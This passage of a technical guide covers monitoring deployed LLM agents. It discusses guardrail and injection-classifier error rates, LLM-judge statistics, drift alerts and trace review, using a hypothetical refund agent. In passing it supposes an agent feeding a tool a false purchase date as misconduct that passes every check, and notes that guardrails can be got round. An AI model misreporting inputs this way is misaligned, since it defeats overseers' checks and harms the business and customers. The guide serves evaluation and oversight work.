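The rate of false triggers on harmless prompts varies widely between products. With every filter at its strictest setting, the three platforms in Unit 42's test blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At those rates, a million harmless conversations would produce between 1,000 and 131,000 false triggers. The rate also depends on the mix of prompts, since 95 of the third platform's 131 false triggers were on mathematics questions. In the part of *Poly-Guard* (2025) based on the EU AI Act, Amazon's guardrail wrongly flagged an average of 28% of harmless queries, while Microsoft's content filter averaged 0.2%. Amazon's rate ranged from 0% to 94% across 27 risk categories.

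The newest comparison, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), tested three open guardrail models on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, injected instructions and harmless text. The models missed 46–59% of what they should have flagged and raised false alarms on 6–10% of the rest. Much of the data consists of deliberate attacks, so the miss rates may not apply to messages from a retailer's customers.

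Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft also tested a way for deployers to check guardrail decisions when privacy rules forbid staff to read conversations. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it to predict whether each guardrail decision was right. For the weakest guardrail, its predictions were 84% accurate, compared with 58% for assuming the guardrail is always right. When the checking model received only a privacy-preserving fingerprint of the text, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points, so this method needs a model that can read the conversations.

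Detectors designed for chat can also wrongly flag an agent's legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) reports a small test of its own security system in which the strictest configuration blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. An injection classifier caused 14 of these errors, each with a stated confidence of 100%. The default configuration, which skips that classifier for the actions it tends to misclassify, blocked none of the 50.

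Language changes the error rates as well. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 labelled agent steps and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's actions and the correct verdicts stayed the same, so the translation caused any change in a guard's verdict beyond its normal random variation. The 19 guards fell into rough groups:

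- Some small guards missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 3.1 percentage points in German and 7.4 in Amharic.
- Several mid-sized guards blocked more harmless steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false-alarm rate rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic.
- The frontier models' error rates moved by about one point at most.

Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions, blocked 12% of the steps under one instruction, but 92% when that instruction was translated into Turkish. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even when the request was removed. This means translation doesn't affect its verdicts, but it also suggests that the guard was not checking whether actions matched the user's request.

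A retailer that opens in Turkey could therefore see its trigger count change while its agent behaves as before. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that translated text can lose expressions that matter to a safety judgment, so tests based on translation may also understate the problem.

None of these tests used a random sample of one business's live traffic. The retailer can use the results to choose which products to try, but it has to measure their error rates on its own conversations. It should also assume that a determined person can get round any of these guardrails.

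### Failures that guardrails do not address

Of the six kinds of failure, standard guardrails mainly address those visible in a single reply, such as an insult or an unsupported claim. Tool-call rules can stop some failures in an agent's steps, but the deployer usually has to write them, because a vendor wouldn't know, for example, that this retailer requires an eligibility check. Most failures that are visible only across several turns get through. Le Jeune and colleagues found that most moderation systems either could not take in a whole conversation or struggled with problems that develop over several messages.

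Standard guardrails do not address technical faults, gradual changes in quality, or misconduct that looks like good work. They miss gradual changes because they check each request separately. The agent that gives the eligibility tool a false purchase date would pass every check in the first table, unless the retailer also ran its date comparison as a tool-call rule.

Guardrails exist to prevent harm, so a detector that stops 80% of attempted frauds is useful even if its log is poor data on behaviour. But AWS re:Post recommends monitoring guardrail metrics to check whether the guardrail works, and a deployer may cite a low trigger count as evidence that its model is safe. The count doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevents either. In October the detector flagged 1,600 real attempts, but the agent would have refused 1,584 of them anyway, so blocking them all would have prevented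 only 16 wrongful refunds. The retailer can only learn that number from shadow mode or replay.

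## Turning flags into failure rates and alerts

A deployer collects flags to learn how often its application fails and whether failures are becoming more common. When failures are rare, a raw count of flags is a poor guide to either, because most flags are false alarms.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose the refund agent misapplies the returns policy in 1,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly conversations, or 0.1%. In 800 of these it pays a customer who was not eligible, and in 200 it refuses one who was. The retailer sends a random 5% of conversations to an LLM judge with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. To get the expected number of true flags, multiply the number of conversations scored by the share that contain a failure and by the recall:

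50,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 30.

For false flags, multiply the number scored by the share without a failure and by the false-alarm rate:

50,000 × 0.999 × 0.02 = 999.

Of the 1,029 flagged conversations, 30 are real failures. That is a precision of about 3%, so a reviewer has to read about 34 flagged conversations to find one real failure. The other 970 failures are not flagged, 950 because they are outside the sample and 20 because the judge passes them.

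The false-alarm rate matters more here than recall. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune their labelling prompts to keep false alarms low while meeting a minimum recall.

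A small test cannot establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 3.6%. With no false alarms, its precision would be 100%. At 3.6%, its precision would be 55% if 5% of traffic were faulty and about 2% if 0.1% were faulty.

Suppose a different failure happens only 10 times a month. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The judge flags 60% of the failures it receives, so each case has a 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, chance of being flagged. The chance of flagging at least one in a month is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. It would take about ten months to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one, and that flag would be among thousands of false ones.

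Teams can score a sample of traces and keep the rest. Splunk, for example, stores every trace but scores only a chosen percentage, so staff can still look up an unscored conversation after a complaint.

### Correcting the failure rate

The judge flags 2.06% of the sample, about 20 times the real failure rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges:

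true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

*Specificity* is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 98%. The top of the fraction subtracts the flags that would appear even if nothing had failed. The bottom adjusts for the failures that the judge misses. For the refund agent, this gives

(0.02058 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00058 / 0.58 = 0.1%.

The formula gives the right answer because the example uses the judge's exact error rates. If the retailer assumes a false-alarm rate of 2% but the real rate is 1.5%, the judge flags about 1.56% of conversations and the formula gives a failure rate of −0.76%, which is impossible. If the real rate is 2.5%, the formula gives 0.96%, almost ten times the true failure rate.

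The retailer can't easily measure the false-alarm rate well enough to avoid this. With 1,000 clean conversations, its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. Dividing by 0.58 gives a standard error of 0.76 points in the corrected failure rate, more than seven times the rate the retailer wants to measure. Reducing that error to half the failure rate would take about 233,000 human-labeled clean conversations. Even if the error rates were known perfectly, chance variation in one month's sample would leave the estimate at 0.1% plus or minus 0.2 points.

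Dobi and colleagues correct Pinterest's published figures only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the refund agent, false alarms make up 97% of the measured rate, so an uncorrected figure would be useless and a corrected one would be very uncertain.

The correction is also unreliable for comparing two models if the judge's error rates were measured on only one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the correction's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Using one model's calibration for both could make the better model appear worse. A retailer that replaces the agent's model therefore has to measure the judge's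 error rates again before it compares failure rates.

### How many human labels the newer methods need

Newer methods combine many judge verdicts with a few human ones. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and subtracts the average difference between judge and human verdicts on a random sample that both have labelled. PPI++, a refined version, also adjusts the weight of the judge's verdicts, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

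*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In simulations with 2,000 cases and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, PPI++ gave some of the narrowest reliable ranges. On real votes comparing pairs of chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels per pair, the 90% ranges from PPI++ and two equivalent methods were 27–30 percentage points wide, compared with 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen.

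All the simulations used true rates between 10% and 90%, where a judge can save a lot of human work. If the refund agent failed in 10% of conversations, 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and adding the judge would reduce it to about 1.6. At a failure rate of 0.1%, however, the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper show almost no benefit. To get a standard error of half the failure rate, the retailer would need about 4,000 random human labels without the judge and 3,900 with it. At five minutes per conversation, labeling 3,900 would take 325 hours and find about four failures. Plain PPI would be worse than ignoring the judge, because it gives full weight to the judge's flags, which are mostly false alarms.

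A deployer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this:

1. Have people label a small set of cases, and use it to estimate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate.
2. Calculate the flag rate that this judge would produce if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates and in the flag rate.
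4. Accept that the application is below the limit only if the observed flag rate is lower than the result.

Their main worked example uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Suppose the retailer has tested its judge on 250 faulty conversations and 1,000 clean ones. With 50,000 verdicts and the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing, the lowest limit the retailer could expect to meet is about 1.4%, or 14 times the real failure rate.

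Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge makes the test more powerful than human labels alone. For a real failure rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.2%, the squared difference between the judge's recall and false-alarm rate would have to exceed about 20, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1. They caution that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. It reduced the average squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that separates cases by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 30%. The gains were largest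 when human labels were scarce, but they are far too small to make 100 labels as useful as 3,900.

### What zero flags mean

The judge in this example would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 50,000 perfectly handled conversations, so if it raised no flags for a month, the retailer should suspect that the judge had stopped working. Zero flags are evidence of good behaviour only if the scorer almost never raises false alarms, as with a well-tested code check.

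For such a scorer, the retailer can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and recall is *r*, the chance of no flags in *n* conversations is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *npr* is about 3, so with 95% confidence

failure rate ≤ 3 / (cases scored × recall).

With 50,000 conversations and 60% recall, the limit is 0.01%, which still allows up to 100 failures a month across all traffic. With 20% recall, the limit is 0.03%, or up to 300 failures a month.

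Recall is itself an estimate. If a scorer caught 30 of 50 test failures, its recall could plausibly be as low as 46%, and the cautious limit would be 0.013%. If recall is unknown, it could be zero, so no limit can be calculated.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't solve this, because with zero flags its numerator is zero or negative, so it cannot return a positive failure rate. Such an estimate would have been misleading in *Catching One in Five*, where the ordering agent's automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

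### Alerts on a daily score

The simplest alert compares an average with a fixed target. In September, Langfuse (2026) began letting users set one from the evaluator's page, and LangChain also offers alerts on average scores. If the refund agent's failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the judge's average pass rate would fall only from 97.94% to 97.88%. With a target of 97%, the alert would not fire until about 1.7% of conversations were failing.

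A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, sets the alert threshold from the normal variation in the data. The retailer scores about 1,667 conversations a day and expects 34 flags, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 5.8. A common rule is to alert when the daily count is three standard deviations above the expected number, which here means 52 flags or more. Chance alone would trigger this alert about once a year.

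The expected count reaches that threshold only when the flag rate rises to 3.1%, which corresponds to a real failure rate of about 1.9% under the Rogan–Gladen formula. Failures would have to increase from about 33 a day to more than 600, and even then the alert would have only about an even chance of firing on any given day.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting increases because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Each day, software updates a running total:

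new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's flags − usual flags − allowance).

The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Suppose the real failure rate rises to 0.5%, which adds about four flags a day. With an allowance of 1.9 flags and an alert when the total passes 33, the CUSUM would detect the increase after about 16 days on average. A control chart with a similar rate of false alerts would take about eight weeks.

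### Checking repeatedly without raising false alerts

Some teams run an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. Each test might have a 5% chance of a false alert, so the chance of at least one grows as the tests are repeated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that such a test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise an alert even if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated monitoring on two sets of human-rated text. A test repeated after every observation raised a false alert in 75% of unchanged streams on one set and 67% on the other.

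Li's alternative works like a betting account that starts with $1. After each score, software places a small bet that quality has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If quality has not changed, the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the retailer can check it as often as it likes and alert at $20. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applied the same idea to a few human labels combined with model-generated ones, and shortened the average time to an alert on question-answering tasks.

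A falling score may come from a change in the judge, for example when its provider updates the model. To detect this, Li had the judge rescore one example from a fixed set of 200 human-rated examples for every five live cases. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. This method detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With a set of 50 examples rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A calibrated version of the cumulative-sum method, given the same scores as the 200-example version, detected the change in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

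If the retailer chooses its 200 examples at random, there is an 82% chance that none will be failures. The retailer could then detect a change in the judge's false-alarm rate but not in its recall. It should therefore include some of the faulty copies made to test the judge.

A single chart for all traffic can also hide a problem in one part of it. When Li made quality drop in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop at any sampling rate tested, but separate monitors for each topic did. The retailer could chart electronics and clothing separately, but each chart adds false alerts, so it would need stricter thresholds.

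At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues check a sudden increase before trusting it, because labelling errors tend to push the measured rate up. They relabel the same sample and send the cases that most affect the result to experts. If the labels were wrong, they measure the error rates again and correct the affected days. A real change can also make the old error rates obsolete, because a judge tested on last month's conversations may be more or less accurate on this month's.

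### Comparing the text itself

Software can also check whether replies have changed without judging whether they are good. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that two statistics for this have become standard in monitoring tools.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* suits continuous measures such as reply length. For each length, it calculates the share of replies at or below that length in each of two periods, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 50,000 replies in each month, a difference of 0.9 percentage points is statistically significant, so the test would often trigger alerts after harmless changes, such as a longer greeting.

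The *Population Stability Index* suits categories, such as whether the agent paid, refused or escalated. For each category, software multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, and adds the results. By a common rule of thumb, teams ignore values below 0.1. If a serious failure rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of conversations, the index would be about 0.006, so teams using this rule would miss the fivefold increase even if the software sorted every conversation correctly.

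Methods that compare whole texts can detect subtler changes, but their thresholds are harder to set. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic methods often require knowing how the data normally varies, or assume it follows a simple pattern, and neither is practical for free text.

Text comparison works better for detecting whether a provider has changed the model, because the deployer can send the same prompts each time, so changes in who the customers are don't affect the result. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from commercial services with replies from the Llama models that Meta had published, and found that 11 of 31 services gave a different distribution of replies in the summer of 2024. The retailer could run a test like this every night, but it would show only whether the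 model had changed, not whether the agent had become worse at refunds.

### Ways to detect smaller increases

The table shows how far the real failure rate has to rise from 0.1% before a three-standard-deviation alert has about an even chance of firing. The code check has 60% recall and one false alarm per 10,000 clean conversations. The second judge passes 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

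| What the retailer charts | Failure rate needed |
|---|---|
| Random 5%, one day | 1.9% |
| Random 5%, seven days together | 0.8% |
| Random 5%, 30 days together | 0.4% |
| Random 5%, one day, with a second judge on flagged cases | 0.6% |
| Same number of scores but mostly refunds, one day | 0.5%, if only refunds get worse |
| LLM judge on all traffic, one day | 0.5% |
| Code check on all traffic, one day | 0.2% |

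*Cheap checks on all traffic* help most when code can recognise the failure. In a month, the code check would raise about 600 true flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 86%. It would almost certainly catch at least one case of a failure that happens 10 times a month. Latitude's *Sampling* cites rare failures as a reason not to sample the traces its automatic flaggers read, and Splunk lets deployers limit sampling to LLM judges so that code checks can run on all traffic. But the resulting counts over-represent faults that are easy to define. If the agent stops making date errors and starts misreading an ambiguous policy clause, the code check will show an improvement.

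*Targeted sampling* spends more of the judging budget where failures are likely or costly. Suppose 200,000 of the refund agent's conversations end in a refund, including the 800 with wrongful refunds. The retailer could score 40,000 of these and 10,000 of the other 800,000 conversations. The sample would contain about 162 failures instead of 50 at the same cost, but precision would still be only about 9%.

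The share of failures in this sample is 0.33%, more than three times the real rate. The retailer scored one in 5 refund conversations and one in 80 of the others, so to correct the estimate, each scored refund conversation has to count as 5 and each of the others as 80. This makes the estimate sensitive to chance, because one extra failure among the scored non-refund conversations adds 80 failures to the estimated monthly total.

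Pinterest chooses its sample partly by a risk score from another model, then reweights the results in the same way. It found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way with the same number of labels. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score made the estimate's range 46% narrower, but very heavy use made it almost three times as wide as moderate use did.

*Longer windows* reduce random variation but delay alerts and hide short episodes. If a faulty release raised the failure rate to 3% for one day, the daily alert would probably fire. The weekly average would be about 0.5%, too low for the weekly alert. The table also assumes that days differ only by chance. At Pinterest, changes in the mix of topics and inconsistent labelling often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and collecting more scores doesn't remove either cause.

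*A second judge on flagged cases* removes many false alarms and costs little, because it reads only about 1,000 conversations a month. In this example, it would keep 27 of the 30 true flags and about 50 of the 999 false ones, raising precision from 3% to 35%. But it doesn't check the conversations that the first judge passed, so it can't recover missed failures, and the three true flags it drops lower overall recall from 60% to 54%. The retailer has to use the lower figure in its calculations. If both judges misread the same policy clause, the second will also confirm more false alarms than its own error rate suggests. The retailer can measure what share of failures the pair misses by running planted failures through both judges. Reading a few hundred of the passed conversations wouldn't be enough, because only about one in 2,400 contains a failure.

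## Reading traces and deciding what to fix

Scores and alerts cover only the failures that someone has already defined. The refund agent may fail in ways nobody at the retailer has thought of, and staff usually have to read conversations to find those failures. They also need to read conversations after an alert, because a rising failure rate doesn't show what to change.

### Reviewing a sample by hand

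*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure adapted from qualitative research. A reviewer reads a sample of traces, writes free-form notes on what went wrong, groups the notes into failure types and counts each type. In their longer guide, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar present their advice as opinion from experience, and they cite no controlled comparison with other methods. They also teach a paid course on the subject.

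Husain and Shankar suggest using software to cluster the traces and pick a varied set, which should turn up more types of failure than a random sample. But a varied set overrepresents unusual conversations, so its counts don't show how common each failure is. The retailer could start by reading 100 random conversations and 50 chosen for variety, and calculate failure rates only from the random ones.

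The reviewer should be someone who knows the customers and the rules. For the refund agent, an experienced returns supervisor would be better than the engineer who wrote the instructions. The supervisor reads each conversation from start to finish, including the tool results, and records the first error, since early errors often cause later ones. Recording only the first error saves time but undercounts faults that come late in a conversation, so the supervisor has to read a new sample once engineers have fixed the early ones.

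The notes should include problems that the model didn't cause. In an example from *AI Evals*, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because it has no tool for fetching one. Husain and Shankar also advise reviewers not to look for causes yet. This leaves reviewers time to read more conversations, and engineers investigate only the problems that turn out to matter.

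Suppose the supervisor finds something wrong in 24 of the 100 random conversations and groups the notes like this:

| What went wrong | Conversations | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number the customer has already given | 9 | Fixes the code that shortens long histories, and adds a code check |
| Doesn't say when the money will arrive | 7 | Adds a line to the agent's instructions |
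| Passes the case to staff without telling the customer | 5 | Changes the instructions, and adds an LLM judge |
| Applies the clothing policy to shoes | 1 | Adds a code check |
| Offers store credit when the policy requires cash | 1 | Adds an LLM judge |
| Treats a question about returns as a request for one | 1 | Looks for more cases |

Priorities depend on both the failure counts and how serious each failure is. A wrongly withheld cash refund may matter more than nine repeated questions. Some problems need a fix but not a permanent check, because the check would cost more than it saved.

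The last step is to write a check for each failure worth tracking. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar recommend testing a code check on some examples that should pass and some that should fail under each condition of the rule. For an LLM judge, they recommend about 100 to 200 labelled conversations per failure type, ideally including at least 30 failures for refining the judge and another 30 for the final test. If 5% of conversations contain the failure, the supervisor would have to read about 1,200 random ones to find those 60. Searching for likely cases is much faster, and copies of conversations edited to contain the failure can supply the rest.

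Reading the first 100 conversations at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, but the whole process takes far longer. Husain and Shankar say error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their projects.

### Why a reader finds failures that no scorer covers

A scorer applies criteria written in advance, but people may not recognise a criterion until they read a conversation that violates it. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that hands refund requests to a person, as the policy requires. A judge that checks for compliance would pass all these conversations, but someone who reads several of them may realise that the process frustrates customers and that the policy or the handover needs to change. Husain and Shankar call this change in standards *criteria drift*.

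For the same reason, they advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading any traces. Reviewers who work through a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. An AI assistant can have a similar effect if it suggests problems too early, so they recommend annotating at least 30 traces unaided. After that, an assistant can search the remaining traces for similar cases, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that does this. The tool updates the list of failure types as the reviewer works and uses the reviewer's labels to choose which traces to show next.

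Reading a small sample mostly finds common failures. If a failure affects 3% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. Readers also miss things they aren't looking for, as Rahman and colleagues' annotators missed unsafe actions.

### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces and stopping when new ones no longer reveal new types of failure. It is easy to stop too early. Even after 20 random traces in a row reveal nothing new, up to 14% of all traces could contain a type of failure that hasn't been seen yet.

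The *Good–Turing estimator*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a better idea of what remains. It was developed for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species:

chance that the next conversation shows a new failure type ≈ types seen exactly once / conversations read.

The supervisor saw three types of failure exactly once each in 100 conversations, so the estimate is 3%. Across the retailer's traffic, that would be about 30,000 conversations a month with a type of failure that isn't in the table. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, but it shows why the three single cases matter even if none is serious.

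A reviewer who recalculates an upper limit on this chance after every conversation, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides upper limits that remain valid whenever the reviewer stops, using the same betting idea that makes it safe to check a drift alert repeatedly. On real traces from coding agents, these limits were tighter than a Good–Turing limit designed for a single look at the data. The method is designed for testing before release, but a retailer could apply it to a random sample of live conversations, as long as the agent and its customers don't change during the review.

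### Software that looks for patterns

Some patterns appear only across many conversations. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses refunds for gifts more often than for other purchases. A supervisor who sees two such refusals in 100 conversations can't tell whether they happened because the items were gifts. Several tools use language models to look for such patterns in large collections of traces.

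IBM's *Agentic CLEAR* has an LLM judge assess each trace, then groups the judge's comments into recurring issues. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers a preview feature called Bits Evals that uses online scores or customers' ratings to draft test cases and evaluators, and staff choose which to keep. Both tools save sorting time, but they can't identify a problem that no judge has commented on and no customer has reported.

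Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system from the data company Scale AI that looks for patterns in the traces themselves. It takes a question, such as why runs fail, and divides the work among several AI agents:

1. *Scouts* read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. For the retailer, one might be that the agent often refuses gifts because the customer's name isn't on the order.
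2. An *orchestrator* chooses which hypotheses to test.
3. Each *investigator* tests one hypothesis on every trace. It might have a model record whether each item was a gift, then compare the rate of wrongful refusals for gifts and other purchases.
4. The investigator marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed findings go into the report, each with its frequency, example traces and a suggested fix.

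In one test, the system analysed runs of an agent answering expert-level exam questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers where the agent had used Python, the code implemented the wrong mathematical model but ran without an error, so an error log would show nothing unusual. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never caught the mistake, because it only checked for consistency within the same wrong model.

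The main trial tested whether the reports help engineers. Manglik and colleagues randomly gave each of 12 professional agent developers one of two reports on a spreadsheet agent, one from Insights Generator and the other from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working with several subagents. The developers weren't told which system had produced their report. Each had 90 minutes to improve the prompts, tools and code around the model. The original agent solved 27.0% of the held-out tasks. The developers' versions averaged 43.2% with the Claude Code report and 57.4% with the Insights Generator report.

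That is a large difference for six people per group, but everyone in a group read the same report, so the trial compared two reports more than two systems. It also had no group without a report, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gain came from analysing traces. A separate experiment suggests that a lot of improvement is possible without trace analysis. An automated coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised the pass rate on spreadsheet tasks from a little over 40% to 78%. With Insights Generator reports, it reached 84%.

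The results on long professional tasks were much weaker. The original agent solved 19.4% of the tasks, and developers averaged 20.5% with the Insights Generator report and 18.4% with the other report. Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two systems almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, but they agreed little with one another.

An analysis of the spreadsheet or exam runs cost about $44 on average and took 48 minutes. On the longer professional tasks, the cost rose to about $174 without a spending limit. A cheaper open-weight model reduced it to between $8 and $19.

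Manglik and colleagues tested the system on benchmark runs with known outcomes. The retailer doesn't know which of its conversations failed, so it would have to compare conversations that drew complaints with the others or use the judge's unreliable verdicts. The models that extract details from each trace also make mistakes, which can make a rare pattern look common. With enough hypotheses, some will appear to hold by chance. Before acting on a reported pattern, the supervisor should read some of the example traces and check whether the pattern also appears in the next month's conversations.

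*Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, used language models calibrated on human-labelled samples to classify misbehaviour in production traces. FutureSearch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could read a whole trace from real traffic in one session and catch tool failures and reasoning errors that its staff overlooked when skimming. This is one company's impression, with no count of what the model missed.

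### How many firms do each step

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025.

| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some observability | 89% | 94% |
| Tracing of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | Not given |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

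In LangChain's survey, more than half of respondents with agents in production did not score live traffic, although nearly all had some form of observability. LangChain sells tools for both. The survey was open to anyone, and 63% of respondents worked in technology, so the figures probably overstate adoption among businesses in general. LangChain also found that 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges.

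*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 case studies with survey responses on 86 deployed systems, collected in 2025. Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question about checking methods, 74% relied on human checking, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules, with some using more than one. Because the sample is so small, the true share for human checking could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Human checking also includes users who verify an answer and engineers who approve an agent's proposed action, so the figure does not measure how many firms read stored traces.

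Every case-study team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and the team sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is essential because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, as Mohammadi's was about the cancelled subscription.

A newer survey of more than 1,000 people who build with AI suggests that informal evaluation remains common. The investment firm Amplify Partners reports in *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026) that respondents monitored quality most, followed by cost. The most common evaluation method was still an informal look at the output, according to Yaron (2026) in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey. Informal evaluation is riskier when agents can change data, and 89% of respondents building agents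 said theirs could, up from 52% in the previous year's survey.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a smaller vendor survey of 95 people with live agents, found that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools.

### From a finding to a fix

Collecting scores doesn't necessarily lead to improvements. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who built products on language models, 17 of whom described difficulty turning evaluation results into changes. The paper identifies two main causes.

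Some results were too vague to act on. One tester told a team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation. Other results were specific but had many possible causes. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the document search or a combination of them. One practitioner said that a score of 4.6 out of 10 was very hard to improve without knowing its cause.

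The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and rely on people's accounts of their own work. Newer models may make diagnosis easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research on whether a failure comes from the model or from the software around it. In that research, the best automated judge agreed fairly well with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

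Traces show where a conversation went wrong. For example, when the refund agent has applied the clothing policy to shoes, the supervisor can open the trace and see which policy passage the search returned. If it returned the clothing policy, an engineer should look at the search. If it returned the shoe policy, the engineer should check whether the full passage reached the model, since some software shortens long inputs. If the full passage reached the model, the likely causes are the instructions or the model itself.

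Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the result. Because the same input can produce different outputs, the engineer should also run each failed case several times. Suppose the agent makes the shoe mistake in two out of five runs. After a change that does nothing, three runs in a row would still all be correct 22% of the time, and six in a row about 5% of the time.

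The engineer should also rerun conversations that the agent handled correctly, because prompt edits can break behaviour that already worked, as Commey's generic rules did. Most respondents to the Amplify survey still adapted their models' behaviour by editing prompts. Once the fix is live, the engineer uses the new check to see whether the failure has become less common, and adds the failed conversation to the offline test set to keep the failure from returning in a later release.

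### Whether anyone acts on an alert

There is little published evidence on how often teams act on alerts from LLM monitoring or who receives them, and the published results of the surveys above don't cover either question. The closest evidence comes from van der Maden's interviews. One practitioner asked what the team would do if its score for whether answers matched their sources fell to 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer, and the most specific plan was "we'll monitor for trends." Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Another practitioner said that when problems emerged late in development, teams released the product anyway and never invested in fixing them.

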